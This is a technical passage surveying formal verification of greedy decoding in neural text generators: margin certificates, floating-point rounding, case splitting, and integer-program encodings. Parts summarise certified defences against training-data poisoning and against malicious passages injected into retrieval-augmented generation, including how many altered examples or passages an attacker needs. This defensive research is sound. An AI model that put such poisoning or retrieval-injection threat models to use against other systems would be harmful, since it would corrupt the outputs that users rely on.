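The factor of 2 is often pessimistic. It counts shifts common to all the logits, which cannot change the argmax, and Du and colleagues point out that the largest change is usually in the logit of a token that has no chance of being the argmax. Bounding ℓ_{y_t} − ℓ_v separately for each other token v avoids both problems. The certificate then requires the candidate set at every step to contain only y_t.

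Following one sequence loses no precision if these logit differences are bounded exactly. If the output is the same for every z in Z, with no ties, then every z produces the reference prefix and y_t has the highest logit at each step, so the test always passes. When a verifier fails to certify such an output, its bounds are therefore too loose.

A small enough region around z₀ also passes whenever the reference run has no ties. The margins at z₀ are then all positive, and because the logits are continuous, their changes approach zero as the region shrinks to z₀.

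### A five-step example

Let the latent vector be a single number z in [−1, 1], with z₀ = 0. The decoder writes "The food was good" and then the end marker.

| Step | Token | Margin g_t | Limit e_t | 2e_t | g_t > 2e_t? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | food | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | yes |
| 3 | was | 6.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | yes |
| 4 | good | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | no |
| 5 | end marker | 5.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | yes |

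The first three tokens are certified, but the induction stops at step 4, where the second-highest logit belongs to "great". The large margin at step 5 doesn't help, because it applies to the token after "The food was good", and for some z the decoder may have produced "The food was great" instead.

The failure may be a false alarm. If ℓ_good = 7.4 + 0.7z and ℓ_great = 6.3 + 0.6z, their difference is at least 1.0 on the whole region, so bounding it directly certifies all five tokens. If instead ℓ_great = 6.3 − 0.6z, the decoder outputs "great" when z is below about −0.85. No stability certificate exists for the full region in that case, so the verifier must either follow both words or certify a smaller region.

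The table also shows how much smaller that region must be. Suppose z lies in [−r, r] and each e_t shrinks in proportion to r. Step t then passes if r is less than g_t/(2e_t), using the values in the table, which gives limits of 4.00, 1.58, 3.88, 0.79 and 2.78 for the five steps. The whole output passes only if r is below 0.79, the limit for the fourth token.

### Why longer outputs are harder

The certified radius of an output is the smallest of the radii for its steps, so adding a token can reduce it but never increase it. The limits e_t may also grow at later steps. A recurrent decoder updates its state once per token, and the bounds can get looser with each update. In a transformer, each new token adds a position for attention to cover.

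Exact ties give a rough idea of how quickly the odds of certifying a whole output fall with its length. Khan and Kumar R found that the two highest stored logits were equal at 1.5 percent of positions in a small language model. At a tie, the margin is zero, so no positive e_t can pass. If ties occurred independently, about 47 percent of 50-token outputs would avoid them, but only about 5 percent of 200-token outputs would. Ties are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

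In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) measured how far a certificate of this form reaches. In their problem, an attacker alters up to k training examples and the prompt stays fixed. They divide the training data into separate shards and train one model on each. The models then vote on every token, and the winning token joins a shared prefix.

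Each altered example affects only the model trained on its shard. At worst, that model's vote moves from the winning token to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. k altered examples therefore cannot change a token that leads by at least 2k + 1 votes. With 20 models and a vote of 15 to 5, the lead is 10, so the token is safe against four altered examples, but a fifth could produce a tie.

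This guarantee assumes that the prefix is unchanged, so a guarantee for the tenth token doesn't apply if the attacker changes the second. Ghitu and Wicker therefore take the minimum over positions, so a stretch of text is safe against k altered examples only if every token in it is. The reasoning is the same as for a latent region, except that the lead in votes replaces the margin and 2k replaces 2e_t.

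In their main stability experiment, the training data were human preferences between pairs of replies, which developers use to make models helpful and harmless. They split the data into 20 shards. For OLMo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, the average certified prefix was short:

| Altered examples | Certified tokens, basic vote | Certified tokens, with run-off | First token certified, basic vote |
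|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.14 | 8.09 | 94.64% |
| 3 | 2.82 | 6.55 | 83.19% |
| 5 | 1.44 | 3.65 | 70.21% |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.89 | 58.52% |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 45.54% |

The run-off version adds a second round of voting between the leading tokens. In the basic version, certifying against nine altered examples requires a lead of 19 votes, which 20 models can reach only by voting unanimously. The models sampled their votes from sharply peaked distributions rather than taking the argmax, so the experiment is close to greedy decoding but not identical.

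When Ghitu and Wicker had the models vote on whole five-token phrases, some later phrases were more robust than earlier ones because the replies had settled into stock refusals. But robust later phrases cannot make up for a weak step near the beginning.

Less demanding claims are easier to certify. With five altered examples, the first token was certified not to change for 70.21 percent of prompts. In a similar test, the first token was certified not to become that of a specified harmful reply for 99.10 percent of prompts. Another experiment used 500 models to choose software tools. In the median case, an attacker would have had to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to force a different valid tool call. Running the 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

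### How rounding exposes small margins

We can use rounding errors to test how often greedy outputs contain a fragile step. Running the same model on different hardware shifts its logits slightly. If the text changes, the first-divergence certificate implies that the margin at the first difference was at most twice the largest shift.

The shifts occur because the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. Computing (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. GPU programs split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the batch size.

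Thinking Machines, an AI company, argues that identical requests to a server can receive different replies, even under greedy decoding, mainly because the batch size changes with how many other people are using the server. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

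Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the 12 outputs were not all identical for more than 90 percent of the problems. In a 32-bit format, the share was 2.2 percent.

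At one point where the two runs diverged, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the second, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so the two logits differed by about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. For logits between 16 and 32, a single rounding step in bfloat16 could account for this change.

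Differences also tend to appear early. Du and colleagues compared two 16-bit formats and found that the median first difference came after 34 to 50 tokens for models outside the Qwen family. One Qwen model's outputs usually differed almost from the start. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared types of GPU and found that bfloat16 outputs first differed after an average of 65 to 208 tokens, in reasoning texts thousands of tokens long. Computing in 32 bits delayed the average first difference to as late as 3,551 tokens.

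A greedy output can change at later steps even when the first-step margin is large. Kasa and colleagues ran GPT-2 on three prompts with batch sizes of 1 and 32. In bfloat16, the outputs for the two batch sizes diverged at steps 14, 4 and 9 for prompts with first-step margins of 0.017, 0.579 and 2.200, respectively, so the prompt with the smallest margin diverged last. The diverged texts differed at 91 to 119 of their 128 positions. In 32-bit arithmetic, none of the three prompts diverged.

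These results suggest that long stability certificates will be rare for latent regions large enough to include a visible change, such as a different topic or tone. Du and colleagues measured a typical logit shift of only 0.026 between the two formats in TinyLlama, yet 59 of its 100 outputs changed. A latent region of that size would usually move the logits much further. Short or formulaic outputs are better candidates for certification, and long chains of reasoning are the worst. Du and colleagues also found that models trained for reasoning had near-ties 1.7 times as often as comparable models trained to follow instructions.

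However, a change of wording may be harmless. On one set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that code written in the two formats had the same test outcome 97.6 percent of the time, although the text was identical only 26.2 percent of the time. A stability certificate would fail on most of these programs, even where the change doesn't affect whether the code works, which is the property that matters.

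### From real arithmetic to the decoder that runs

The induction proof treats logits as real numbers, but a deployed decoder rounds them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier that is sound for the exact network can be unsound for the program that runs it.

Suppose a network computes the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in 64-bit floating point. A verifier that cancels the two large numbers first obtains the exact answer, 1, and reports the interval [1, 1]. A deployed program that adds from left to right loses the 1 in rounding and returns 0, which lies outside the interval. The mismatch arises because the verifier analysed a different order of operations, even though it made no rounding error.

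Verifiers such as DeepPoly widen their bounds to cover their own rounding. Their bounds are therefore sound for the exact network, but not necessarily for the deployed one. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed behaviour of these networks. These networks were deliberate attacks, but a near-tie between tokens can cause the same failure by accident.

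In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found counterexamples even for an image certifier formally proved correct in real arithmetic. In each case, the certifier declared an image robust, but the network gave a different label to another image within the certified distance. These distances were too small to matter in practice in 32-bit arithmetic, but some were large enough to matter in 16-bit formats.

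The remedy is to subtract a rounding allowance from the margin. Murray uses two allowances, one for the margin computed at the reference input and one for the margin at any other input in the region. The same idea works for a decoder. Let ρ_t limit the rounding error in any logit on the reference prefix, for every z in Z and every order of operations that the deployed system may use. Rounding can then distort the margin measured at z₀ by up to 2ρ_t and the margin at another z by a further 2ρ_t. If g_t is now the measured margin, the condition becomes

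g_t > 2e_t + 4ρ_t.

The induction then works as before, because the prefix consists of discrete tokens and so has no rounding error. In the five-step example, an allowance of ρ_t = 0.2 raises the required margin at step 2 from 1.2 to 2.0. The actual margin is 1.9, so the certified prefix shrinks from three tokens to one.

A useful ρ_t is hard to calculate for a large decoder. Murray covers only fully connected networks with ReLUs and assumes that activation functions add no rounding, which excludes the softmax in attention. A transformer also stores keys and values from earlier positions, so ρ_t must include the errors they carry. Du and colleagues attribute 29 of TinyLlama's 59 changed outputs to error that had built up in earlier computation. In each of the 29, the margin at the first difference was at least 0.001.

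Worst-case allowances also grow with the number of terms in a sum. Murray finds them practical only if that number, multiplied by the largest relative error of one rounding, is below 1. TinyLlama's hidden vectors have 2,048 entries, and the largest relative rounding error in bfloat16 is about 0.0039, so the product is 8. An allowance that assumes every addition rounds to bfloat16 would therefore be useless for this model. In 32-bit arithmetic, the product is about 0.0001.

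Higher precision takes more memory and time, but the decoder does not need it everywhere. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to 32 bits for each calculation. This uses 34 percent less memory than a full 32-bit model, and outputs diverged in less than 3.4 percent of cases. Du and colleagues recompute only the last layer in 32 bits, and only when the margin is below 0.001. This raised the share of identical TinyLlama outputs on mathematics problems from 41 to 63 percent and slowed generation by less than 4 percent. Neither method guarantees a limit on ρ_t, so neither can replace the allowance in a proof.

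Fixing the order of operations helps more directly. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic can bound the deployed result if the verifier knows which order of operations produces the extreme values. If the deployed program always uses one order, the verifier can analyse that order in the same numerical format. Some existing GPU programs keep the order the same for every batch size, and Kasa and colleagues found that they take about 1.3 to 1.5 times the usual running time for large batches. The proof covers interval arithmetic, whose bounds are often too loose to certify a long text.

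## What happens to the bounds once a token can change?

If a real tie inside the latent region leaves two candidate tokens at some step, the verifier can split or join. Splitting follows each candidate as a separate case with its own prefix. Joining covers both embeddings with one larger region and continues with a single case. Both are sound, but splitting can take too long and joining can lose so much precision that the proof fails.

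### Splitting the cases

Within each case, the next step receives one exact embedding, so uncertainty about the token doesn't loosen the bounds. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) makes the same point about neural controllers. If a verifier can divide the possible states into finitely many subsets that each lead to one action, it can use that action in place of the network's output and doesn't have to approximate the network.

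The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of contested steps, meaning steps with more than one candidate token. Two candidates at each of 20 steps give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences. If only two of the 20 steps have two candidates and the rest have one, there are four sequences. Earlier contested steps require more bounds, because each case needs its own bounds at every later step. A 20-token text with no contested steps requires bounds on 20 prefixes. One contested step with two candidates raises this to 22 if it is the eighteenth step and to 38 if it is the second.

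A careful verifier splits the latent region along with the prefix. Consider a toy decoder whose tokens are whole numbers, each with itself as its embedding. At every step, the decoder computes a score s and outputs the nearest whole number. An ordinary final layer can do this with the logits

ℓ_v = sv − v²/2,

which equal s²/2 − (s − v)²/2 and are therefore highest for the v closest to s.

Let the latent vector be a single number z in [−0.1, 0.1], and let s = 0.5 + z at every step. The decoder outputs 0 when z is negative and 1 when it is positive, so a 20-token text is all zeros or all ones. If a verifier keeps the full range of z in every case, it finds two candidates at every step and follows all 1,048,576 sequences. It follows only two, apart from the tie at z = 0, if it keeps just z ≤ 0 in the case where the token is 0 and z ≥ 0 in the case where it is 1.

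In a real decoder, the latent vectors that lead to a given token can form a complicated shape. The verifier can approximate that shape by adding a linear relaxation of the condition ℓ_A ≥ ℓ_B to the case that follows A. Leaving the condition out is still sound, but the verifier may then follow sequences that no single latent vector produces.

### Joining over three steps

Joining keeps the number of cases at one, but the enlarged region can allow more candidates at the next step, which enlarge the region again. An example is the toy decoder with the same range of z but a different score, s = 0.5 + z at the first step and s = 2x + z afterwards, where x is the embedding of the previous token.

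At the first step, s lies in [0.4, 0.6], so the decoder outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the next two scores are both within 0.1 of 0. If it outputs 1, the next two scores are close to 2 and 4. The only possible three-token outputs are therefore (0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 4).

A verifier that joins covers the first two candidates with the interval [0, 1] and then proceeds as follows.

| Step | Region for previous token | Range of s | Candidates when joining | Candidates when splitting |
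|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | [0.4, 0.6] | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [−0.1, 2.1] | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| 3 | [0, 2] | [−0.1, 4.1] | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 4 |

At a fourth step, joining would give nine candidates and splitting still only two. The verifier computes the range of s exactly for every region in the table, so the extra candidates come only from joining. The third token is never 3. Splitting proves this with two cases, but joining gives a false alarm.

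Joining works much better when the choice of token has little effect on what follows. If the rule after the first step is s = x/4 + z, the joined region [0, 1] gives scores from −0.1 to 0.35. The only candidate is then 0, so the verifier proves that the second token is 0 whichever token came first. In real text, "good" and "great" might both lead to a full stop with a wide margin. A verifier could join them and still certify the full stop if its bounds over the joined region are tight enough.

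In a transformer, however, a joined region affects every later step, because attention keeps using the embedding at that position or vectors computed from it. A contested token therefore keeps loosening the bounds for the rest of the text, even if the tokens right after it are certain.

### Why transformer branches rarely merge

A verifier can also split into cases first and join similar ones later. Clavière and colleagues did this for their collision-avoidance system. Each case consists of a box of possible aircraft positions and speeds, together with the current manoeuvre. With five manoeuvres, the number of cases can grow fivefold at each control step. When it exceeds a set limit, their verifier takes the two cases with the same manoeuvre whose boxes have the closest centres and merges them, using the smallest box that contains both. It repeats this until the number of cases is within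 the limit.

The running time then grows only linearly with the number of control steps. A higher limit makes the result more precise but takes longer. The verifier never joins cases with different manoeuvres, so the limit must be at least five. Clavière and colleagues set it to five. They recovered some precision by dividing the initial encounters into 198,764 small regions. When the proof failed on a region, they cut it into eight and tried again, up to twice.

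The method suits aircraft because the future depends only on the current state and manoeuvre. Two encounters that began with different turns can reach the same state, after which those turns no longer affect what happens.

At each step, a transformer attends to all earlier tokens. "The food was good" and "The food was great" may continue with exactly the same words, but the hidden vectors for those words differ because each step still attends to the position where the sentences differ. The verifier therefore has to bound the shared continuation twice, once for each prefix.

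Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, different prompts give different hidden vectors at the last position. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers with smooth components and randomly initialised weights, after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Nikolaou and colleagues consider the squared distance between the vectors for two prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. They rule out the first possibility by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights have probability zero of being in a set of volume zero, and gradient descent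 does not move them into it.

Billions of comparisons on six language models also found no two equal vectors. Vectors can be equal if two tokens have identical embeddings, or if the model rounds its values coarsely or uses non-smooth activations such as ReLU. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) measured the distance between vectors and found that it, too, is sensitive to such departures from smoothness.

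The theorem rules out only a merge that loses no precision. Two different hidden vectors can still lead to the same next token, and a verifier can still cover two similar cases with one box. For a transformer, that box must include the stored keys and values from every earlier position where the cases differ. A recurrent decoder summarises the prefix in a single fixed-size state, so the verifier has less to cover, although the box may still be loose.

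### Possible and reachable sequences

A verifier that splits into cases follows each token sequence that its bounds cannot rule out. These include every reachable sequence, plus any unreachable ones that remain because the bounds are loose. The number of possible sequences is a poor guide to how much computation verification needs, because a small latent region may reach only a handful of them. There are |V|^T possible sequences of length T, where |V| is the vocabulary size, or about 1.3 × 10⁹⁰ for 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000.

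Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, measured how much such trees vary for one small model, which has a vocabulary of 53 tokens and generates manufacturing plans, such as sequences of milling and grinding operations. Each state in their tree is a prefix. The tree covers sampling from a single input, not greedy decoding over a latent region. It omits tokens with a probability below 0.5 percent and prefixes with a probability below 0.01 percent.

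| Share of data used for training | Average states | Average paths | Inputs with more than one path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 933.6 | 64.7 | 100% |
| 5% | 55.4 | 5.2 | 82% |
| 10% | 16.3 | 1.0 | 1.8% |

All three rows used the same vocabulary, so the difference comes from how confident the model was. Even the largest tree for the least trained model had only 2,208 states, whereas a vocabulary of 53 tokens allows about 3 × 10³⁴ sequences of length 20. A latent region adds a kind of uncertainty that these trees don't contain, but the tree should stay small there too when the decoder is confident, because its margins are wide.

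### Cutting a line segment into intervals

The reachable outputs are easiest to describe when the latent region is a line segment and the decoder is piecewise linear, that is, made of linear layers and ReLUs. The segment then divides into finitely many intervals, and the decoder's output is constant on each.

Fix a prefix and let α run from 0 to 1 along the segment. The segment divides into a finite number P of pieces on which every logit is linear in α. Within one piece, argmax selects token v where ℓ_v is at least as high as every other logit. Each of these comparisons holds on a single interval, and the intersection of intervals is an interval, so v is selected on at most one interval per piece. The segment therefore has at most P|V| intervals on which the chosen token is constant. A fixed rule for breaking ties does not change this bound.

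At the first step, every point on the segment has the same prefix. The first token is constant on each resulting interval, so the prefix is again fixed at the second step and the same argument applies. If P is large enough for every prefix, there are at most (P|V|)^T intervals after T steps.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm, ExactLine, that finds the linear pieces. It makes the same cuts at ReLUs as ApproxLine but never replaces pieces with boxes. For l layers of d ReLUs, the number of pieces grows at most like d^l, compared with an upper bound of (2^d)^l for an earlier method that handled full-dimensional regions. For the collision-avoidance networks, which have six layers of 50 units, d^l is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ and (2^d)^l is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

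The actual number of pieces is usually much smaller, because most ReLUs do not switch on or off along a given segment. ExactLine often finishes within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Image generators produce more pieces, which is why Mirman and colleagues needed the boxes.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to a collision-avoidance network. This amounts to finding the intervals for a single decoding step. Along one line of possible encounters, they found that the network's advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong one and back again. Testing separate points on the line had missed the stretch with the strong turn.

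How the number of intervals grows over many steps depends on how the decoder uses its latent vector. In the first toy decoder above, every step compared z with 0, so there were two intervals however long the text was. At the other extreme, imagine a decoder that writes out the binary digits of a number z between 0 and 1. At step t, let

ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ = z − c − 2^(−t),

where c is the value of the digits written so far. For z = 0.7, the differences at the first three steps are 0.2, −0.05 and 0.075, so the decoder writes 1, 0, 1.

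For any fixed prefix, the chosen token changes at only one point on the segment. But different prefixes have different switching points, so 20 steps cut the segment into 1,048,576 intervals, each with its own text. All these texts are reachable, so tighter bounds cannot remove any of them. Exponential growth can therefore come from the decoder itself as well as from loose bounds.

More latent dimensions allow more regions even within a single step. Ten straight cuts divide a line into at most 11 pieces, a plane into at most 56 and a ten-dimensional space into at most 1,024. Latent vectors often have dozens of dimensions. After several ReLU layers, the boundaries between tokens also bend.

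Most working transformers are not piecewise linear, because attention uses the softmax, but the division into finitely many intervals still holds for smooth transformers. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the hidden vectors are real-analytic in the input embeddings. If the latent vector enters the decoder as one or more of these embeddings, then for a fixed prefix the difference between two logits is an analytic function of α. On a closed segment, such a function is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many points, so the leading token can change only finitely often. This argument gives no formula for the number of changes, and ExactLine can't locate them because it relies on straight pieces.

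### Parallel and autoregressive readers of text

One way to avoid branching is to predict all the tokens at once, so that no chosen token becomes an input to another choice. In STR-Cert, Shao and colleagues tested three architectures for reading words in photographs, and certified both systems that predict this way and systems that feed chosen tokens into later choices.

The first two architectures straighten the image, extract visual features with a convolutional network and process them in order with a recurrent network (LSTM). One is the frame-based system that merges repeated labels and deletes blanks. The other has an attention decoder, a second LSTM that writes one character at a time and takes the previous character as input. The third, ViTSTR, is a transformer that cuts the image into patches and predicts every character in parallel.

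STR-Cert stops trying to certify the frame-based system if more than three labels remain possible in any frame. Suppose the original labels are f, f, l, y, which reduce to "fly". Changing the second label to l or a blank preserves the word, but changing it to t gives "ftly". In general, a new label preserves the word only if the original label was redundant and the new one is a blank or matches a neighbouring label, so at most three labels per frame can preserve it.

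The rule limits STR-Cert's search to 3^T combinations of labels for T frames. With 11 frames that is 177,147, compared with about 7 × 10¹⁷ if all 42 of the system's labels were possible at every frame. In practice, the search is rarely that long. The bounds on the LSTM get looser as it unrolls, even though no label is fed back, so the number of possible labels usually rises steeply from one frame to the next. STR-Cert stops when it reaches a frame with more than three.

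The table shows how many images STR-Cert certified out of the first 200 correctly read images in IIIT5K, a set of word images from Google searches. The radius is the largest change allowed in any pixel. The times are averages per image.

| Architecture | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.003 | Radius 0.005 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame labels | 98.5% | 76.5% | 48.5% | 49 s |
| Attention decoder (autoregressive) | 91.0% | 68.0% | 39.0% | 92 s |
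| ViTSTR (parallel) | 97.5% | 75.0% | 57.5% | 14 s |

The transformer's advantage in certified images appears only at the largest radius. At the two smaller radii, the frame-based system did slightly better. On IC15, a harder set of images, the shares certified at the largest radius were 18.0, 11.0 and 41.0 percent, in the same order as the table.

For both LSTM-based systems, the certified share dropped sharply on words longer than nine characters, and the attention decoder was hard to certify with STR-Cert on words of 11 or more. The drop was smaller for the transformer, whose depth does not increase with word length.

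These results don't measure how feeding tokens back affects the bounds. The attention decoder receives the previous character as a one-hot vector, and Shao and colleagues give no rule for bounding this vector when the character can change. They also count any changed character as a failure, so a verifier never has to bound what the decoder outputs after a change. It can hold each previous character fixed at its original value, which is sound by the same induction that justifies a stability certificate.

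The attention decoder's lower score therefore reflects loose bounds and, perhaps, a less robust model. The architectures also differ in ways unrelated to feedback. LSTMs are difficult to bound because each cell multiplies pairs of uncertain values. The attention decoder has two LSTMs, the frame-based system has one, and the transformer has none. The transformer also skips the step that straightens the image, has about 700,000 parameters instead of 500,000, and went through ordinary training before adversarial training.

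Such differences can matter as much as the way a system produces its output. With six transformer blocks instead of five, the transformer's certified share on IIIT5K at radius 0.005 fell from 57.5 to 45.0 percent, below the 48.5 percent for the frame-based system with an LSTM. A fair test of feedback would compare two decoders that differ only in whether they use it.

Regardless of these details, parallel decoding has the advantage that the candidates at one position don't affect the bounds at another. Twenty positions with two candidates each allow up to 1,048,576 texts, but the verifier computes the bounds only once. It can then prove that a certain token never appears by checking the 20 candidate sets instead of listing the texts. The drawback is that the decoder chooses each token without using its choices at other positions. This matters little when a photograph determines the word,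 but in open-ended text the decoder might combine parts of two different sentences.

### Following every continuation in RobustRAG

Splitting has produced certificates for autoregressive text in at least one setting, retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers a question using passages from a search engine. An attacker can slip malicious passages into the search results. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence designed to put a known limit on the attacker's influence over each token.

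In the version of RobustRAG that works token by token, the model reads each passage separately and produces a probability for every possible next token. The system adds these probabilities across passages. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a threshold η, the system outputs the leading token. Otherwise, it outputs the token that the model would choose without any passages. It then appends the chosen token to a prefix that all the passages share.

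The certificate starts from the totals for the harmless passages alone. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one malicious passage can change the gap between two totals by at most 1, whatever it contains. Let A − B be the gap between the two largest totals. With η = 4 and one malicious passage, the possible next tokens are as follows.

| Gap A − B | Possible next tokens |
|---|---|
| Above 5 | Leading token |
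| Above 3, up to 5 | Leading token or fallback |
| Above 0, up to 3 | Fallback |

For k′ malicious passages and η of at least k′, the two cut-offs are η + k′ and η − k′. The fallback is essential because it limits a contested step to two possible outcomes, the leading token or the fallback, and the attacker controls neither. Without it, an attacker who could close the gap might be able to insert any token in the vocabulary.

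The certification algorithm keeps a stack of unfinished texts, starting with only the empty text. At each step, it removes one text, computes the gap, and puts back one or two longer versions. When a text is complete, the algorithm moves it to a list of possible responses. If a step falls outside the cases above, certification fails and the certified score is zero. Otherwise, the algorithm scores every response on the list, and the lowest score is the certificate.

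The unfinished texts form a tree with at most two branches at each step. The algorithm assumes that the attacker can choose freely at every contested step, even though there may be no single malicious passage that causes all of those choices together. The result is therefore sound but possibly pessimistic, as it was for the toy decoder that kept the full range of z in every case.

With η = 0, the system uses the fallback only when there is an exact tie, and the certificate has no branching. A gap above k′ guarantees the leading token, and any smaller gap makes certification fail. Xiang and colleagues used this setting for short answers. Using Mistral-7B and ten passages, one of them malicious, they certified correct answers to 37 percent of the questions in one set and 29 percent in another.

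Branching made certification more successful for longer texts. Xiang and colleagues had models write 50 short biographies, which another language model scored from 0 to 100. The table gives average scores for two thresholds.

| Model | Threshold η | Score without attack | Certified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 71.2 | 45.6 (estimate) |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 63.4 | 51.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 70.6 | 38.8 (estimate) |
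| Llama-2-7B | 4 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

The higher threshold makes the system use the fallback more often, so the biographies are worse without an attack but better protected against one. The lower threshold puts every gap up to 2 in the contested range.

Two of the scores are estimates because splitting can produce too many responses to score them all. Ten contested steps are enough to produce 1,024. When a list grew beyond about 1,000 responses, Xiang and colleagues sometimes scored a random sample of 100 instead. The sample may miss the worst response, so its lowest score can be higher than the true minimum. The estimates therefore lack the guarantee that the other certified scores have.

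RobustRAG's guarantee continues past tokens the attacker can change because it certifies the quality of a response, not its exact wording. Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee ends at the first such token, even if the new text is just as good.

The same tree search could work for a latent region, but each branch would take more computation. In RobustRAG, the harmless passages are fixed, so the algorithm gets the totals for a prefix by running the model normally. A latent verifier would have to propagate bounds again for every prefix. It would also have no fallback to limit a contested step to two tokens, unless someone built one into the decoder.

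## Can greedy decoding be verified exactly, and how hard is that?

A stability certificate fails as soon as one token can change, and joining cases can cause false alarms. An exact verifier avoids both problems. It takes a claim about every greedy output from a latent region and returns either a proof or a counterexample. Wang and colleagues built one in 2019 for a small recurrent decoder, but it often ran out of time. Complexity theory explains why time is the main difficulty when the output length is fixed, and shows that no algorithm can answer some questions about decoders that may never stop generating.

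### Greedy decoding as an integer program

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints, in which some variables can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. Linear layers fit this format directly. For a ReLU x = max(0, a) whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the encoding adds a binary variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

x ≥ 0, x ≥ a, x ≤ uδ, x ≤ a − l(1 − δ).

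If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes x ≤ a, so x equals a. If δ = 0, the third becomes x ≤ 0, so x equals 0. This is called the big-M method, after the large constant that switches off an inequality when it should not apply. Here the constants are l and u, which come from interval arithmetic.

Other researchers had already encoded ReLU networks this way. Wang and colleagues added an encoding of the argmax and of the feedback to the next step. It uses one binary variable δ_v per token and a variable m for the highest logit. With l_v as the lower limit on token v's logit and u as the largest upper limit on any logit, the constraints are

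- m ≥ ℓ_v for every token v
- m ≤ ℓ_v + (u − l_v)(1 − δ_v) for every token v
- the δ_v add up to 1.

The next input is the sum of all the embeddings, each multiplied by its δ_v.

The third constraint sets exactly one δ_v to 1. For that token, the second constraint becomes m ≤ ℓ_v. Together with the first, this gives m = ℓ_v, so the token has the highest logit. For every other token, the second constraint has no effect, because its right-hand side is at least u, which m can never exceed. The weighted sum is then the embedding of the token with the highest logit. The sum is linear in the δ_v, so the solver can pass it to the next copy of the network without approximation.

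The program's solutions are therefore the same as the decoder's possible runs in exact arithmetic. When tokens tie for the highest score, the program allows any of them, whereas the real decoder picks one by a fixed rule. Proofs remain sound, but a counterexample that relies on a tie needs a separate check.

Solvers for such programs use branch and bound. They first let each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this relaxed problem has no counterexample, neither does the original. Otherwise, the solver picks a variable with a fractional value and solves two smaller problems, with the variable fixed at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. In the relaxed problem, the next input can be a mixture of embeddings, as it is when a verifier joins cases using a convex hull, so the solver starts by joining cases and splits them only where joining fails.

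Take the earlier example with tokens A and B, where ℓ_A = 2.3 + 0.3h, ℓ_B = 2.05 + 0.25h and h lies in [−1, 1]. The constraint for B is

m ≤ ℓ_B + 0.8(1 − δ_B).

Since m ≥ ℓ_A and ℓ_A exceeds ℓ_B by at least 0.2, δ_B is at most 0.75. The first coordinate of the next input is 1 − 2δ_B, so the relaxed problem allows values from −0.5 to 1. This range includes 0, where the unit 1 − |x₁| equals 1 and causes the false alarm. The solver then branches on δ_B. Setting it to 1 would require ℓ_A ≤ ℓ_B, which is impossible. Setting it to 0 leaves only A's embedding, for which the unit is 0, and this completes the proof.

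Tighter bounds shorten this search but do not change its result. The constant 0.8 comes from bounding ℓ_A and ℓ_B separately. Replacing it with 0.3, the largest possible value of ℓ_A − ℓ_B, limits δ_B to 1/3, so the unit cannot exceed 2/3 even before the solver branches. Bound propagation can also eliminate variables in advance by fixing δ_v at 0 for every token outside the candidate set. Otherwise, 20 decoding steps with a vocabulary of 32,000 would need 640,000 binary variables for the tokens alone.

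### Proving that a text ends

Wang and colleagues wanted to verify that the decoder always stops within K steps, partly because an attacker who can make a model write very long outputs can waste a provider's computing time.

Their program contains K copies of the decoder. For each step, the program subtracts the end marker's logit from the highest logit of any other token. The difference is positive if the decoder continues and negative if it stops. The program then searches for the input that maximizes the smallest of the K differences.

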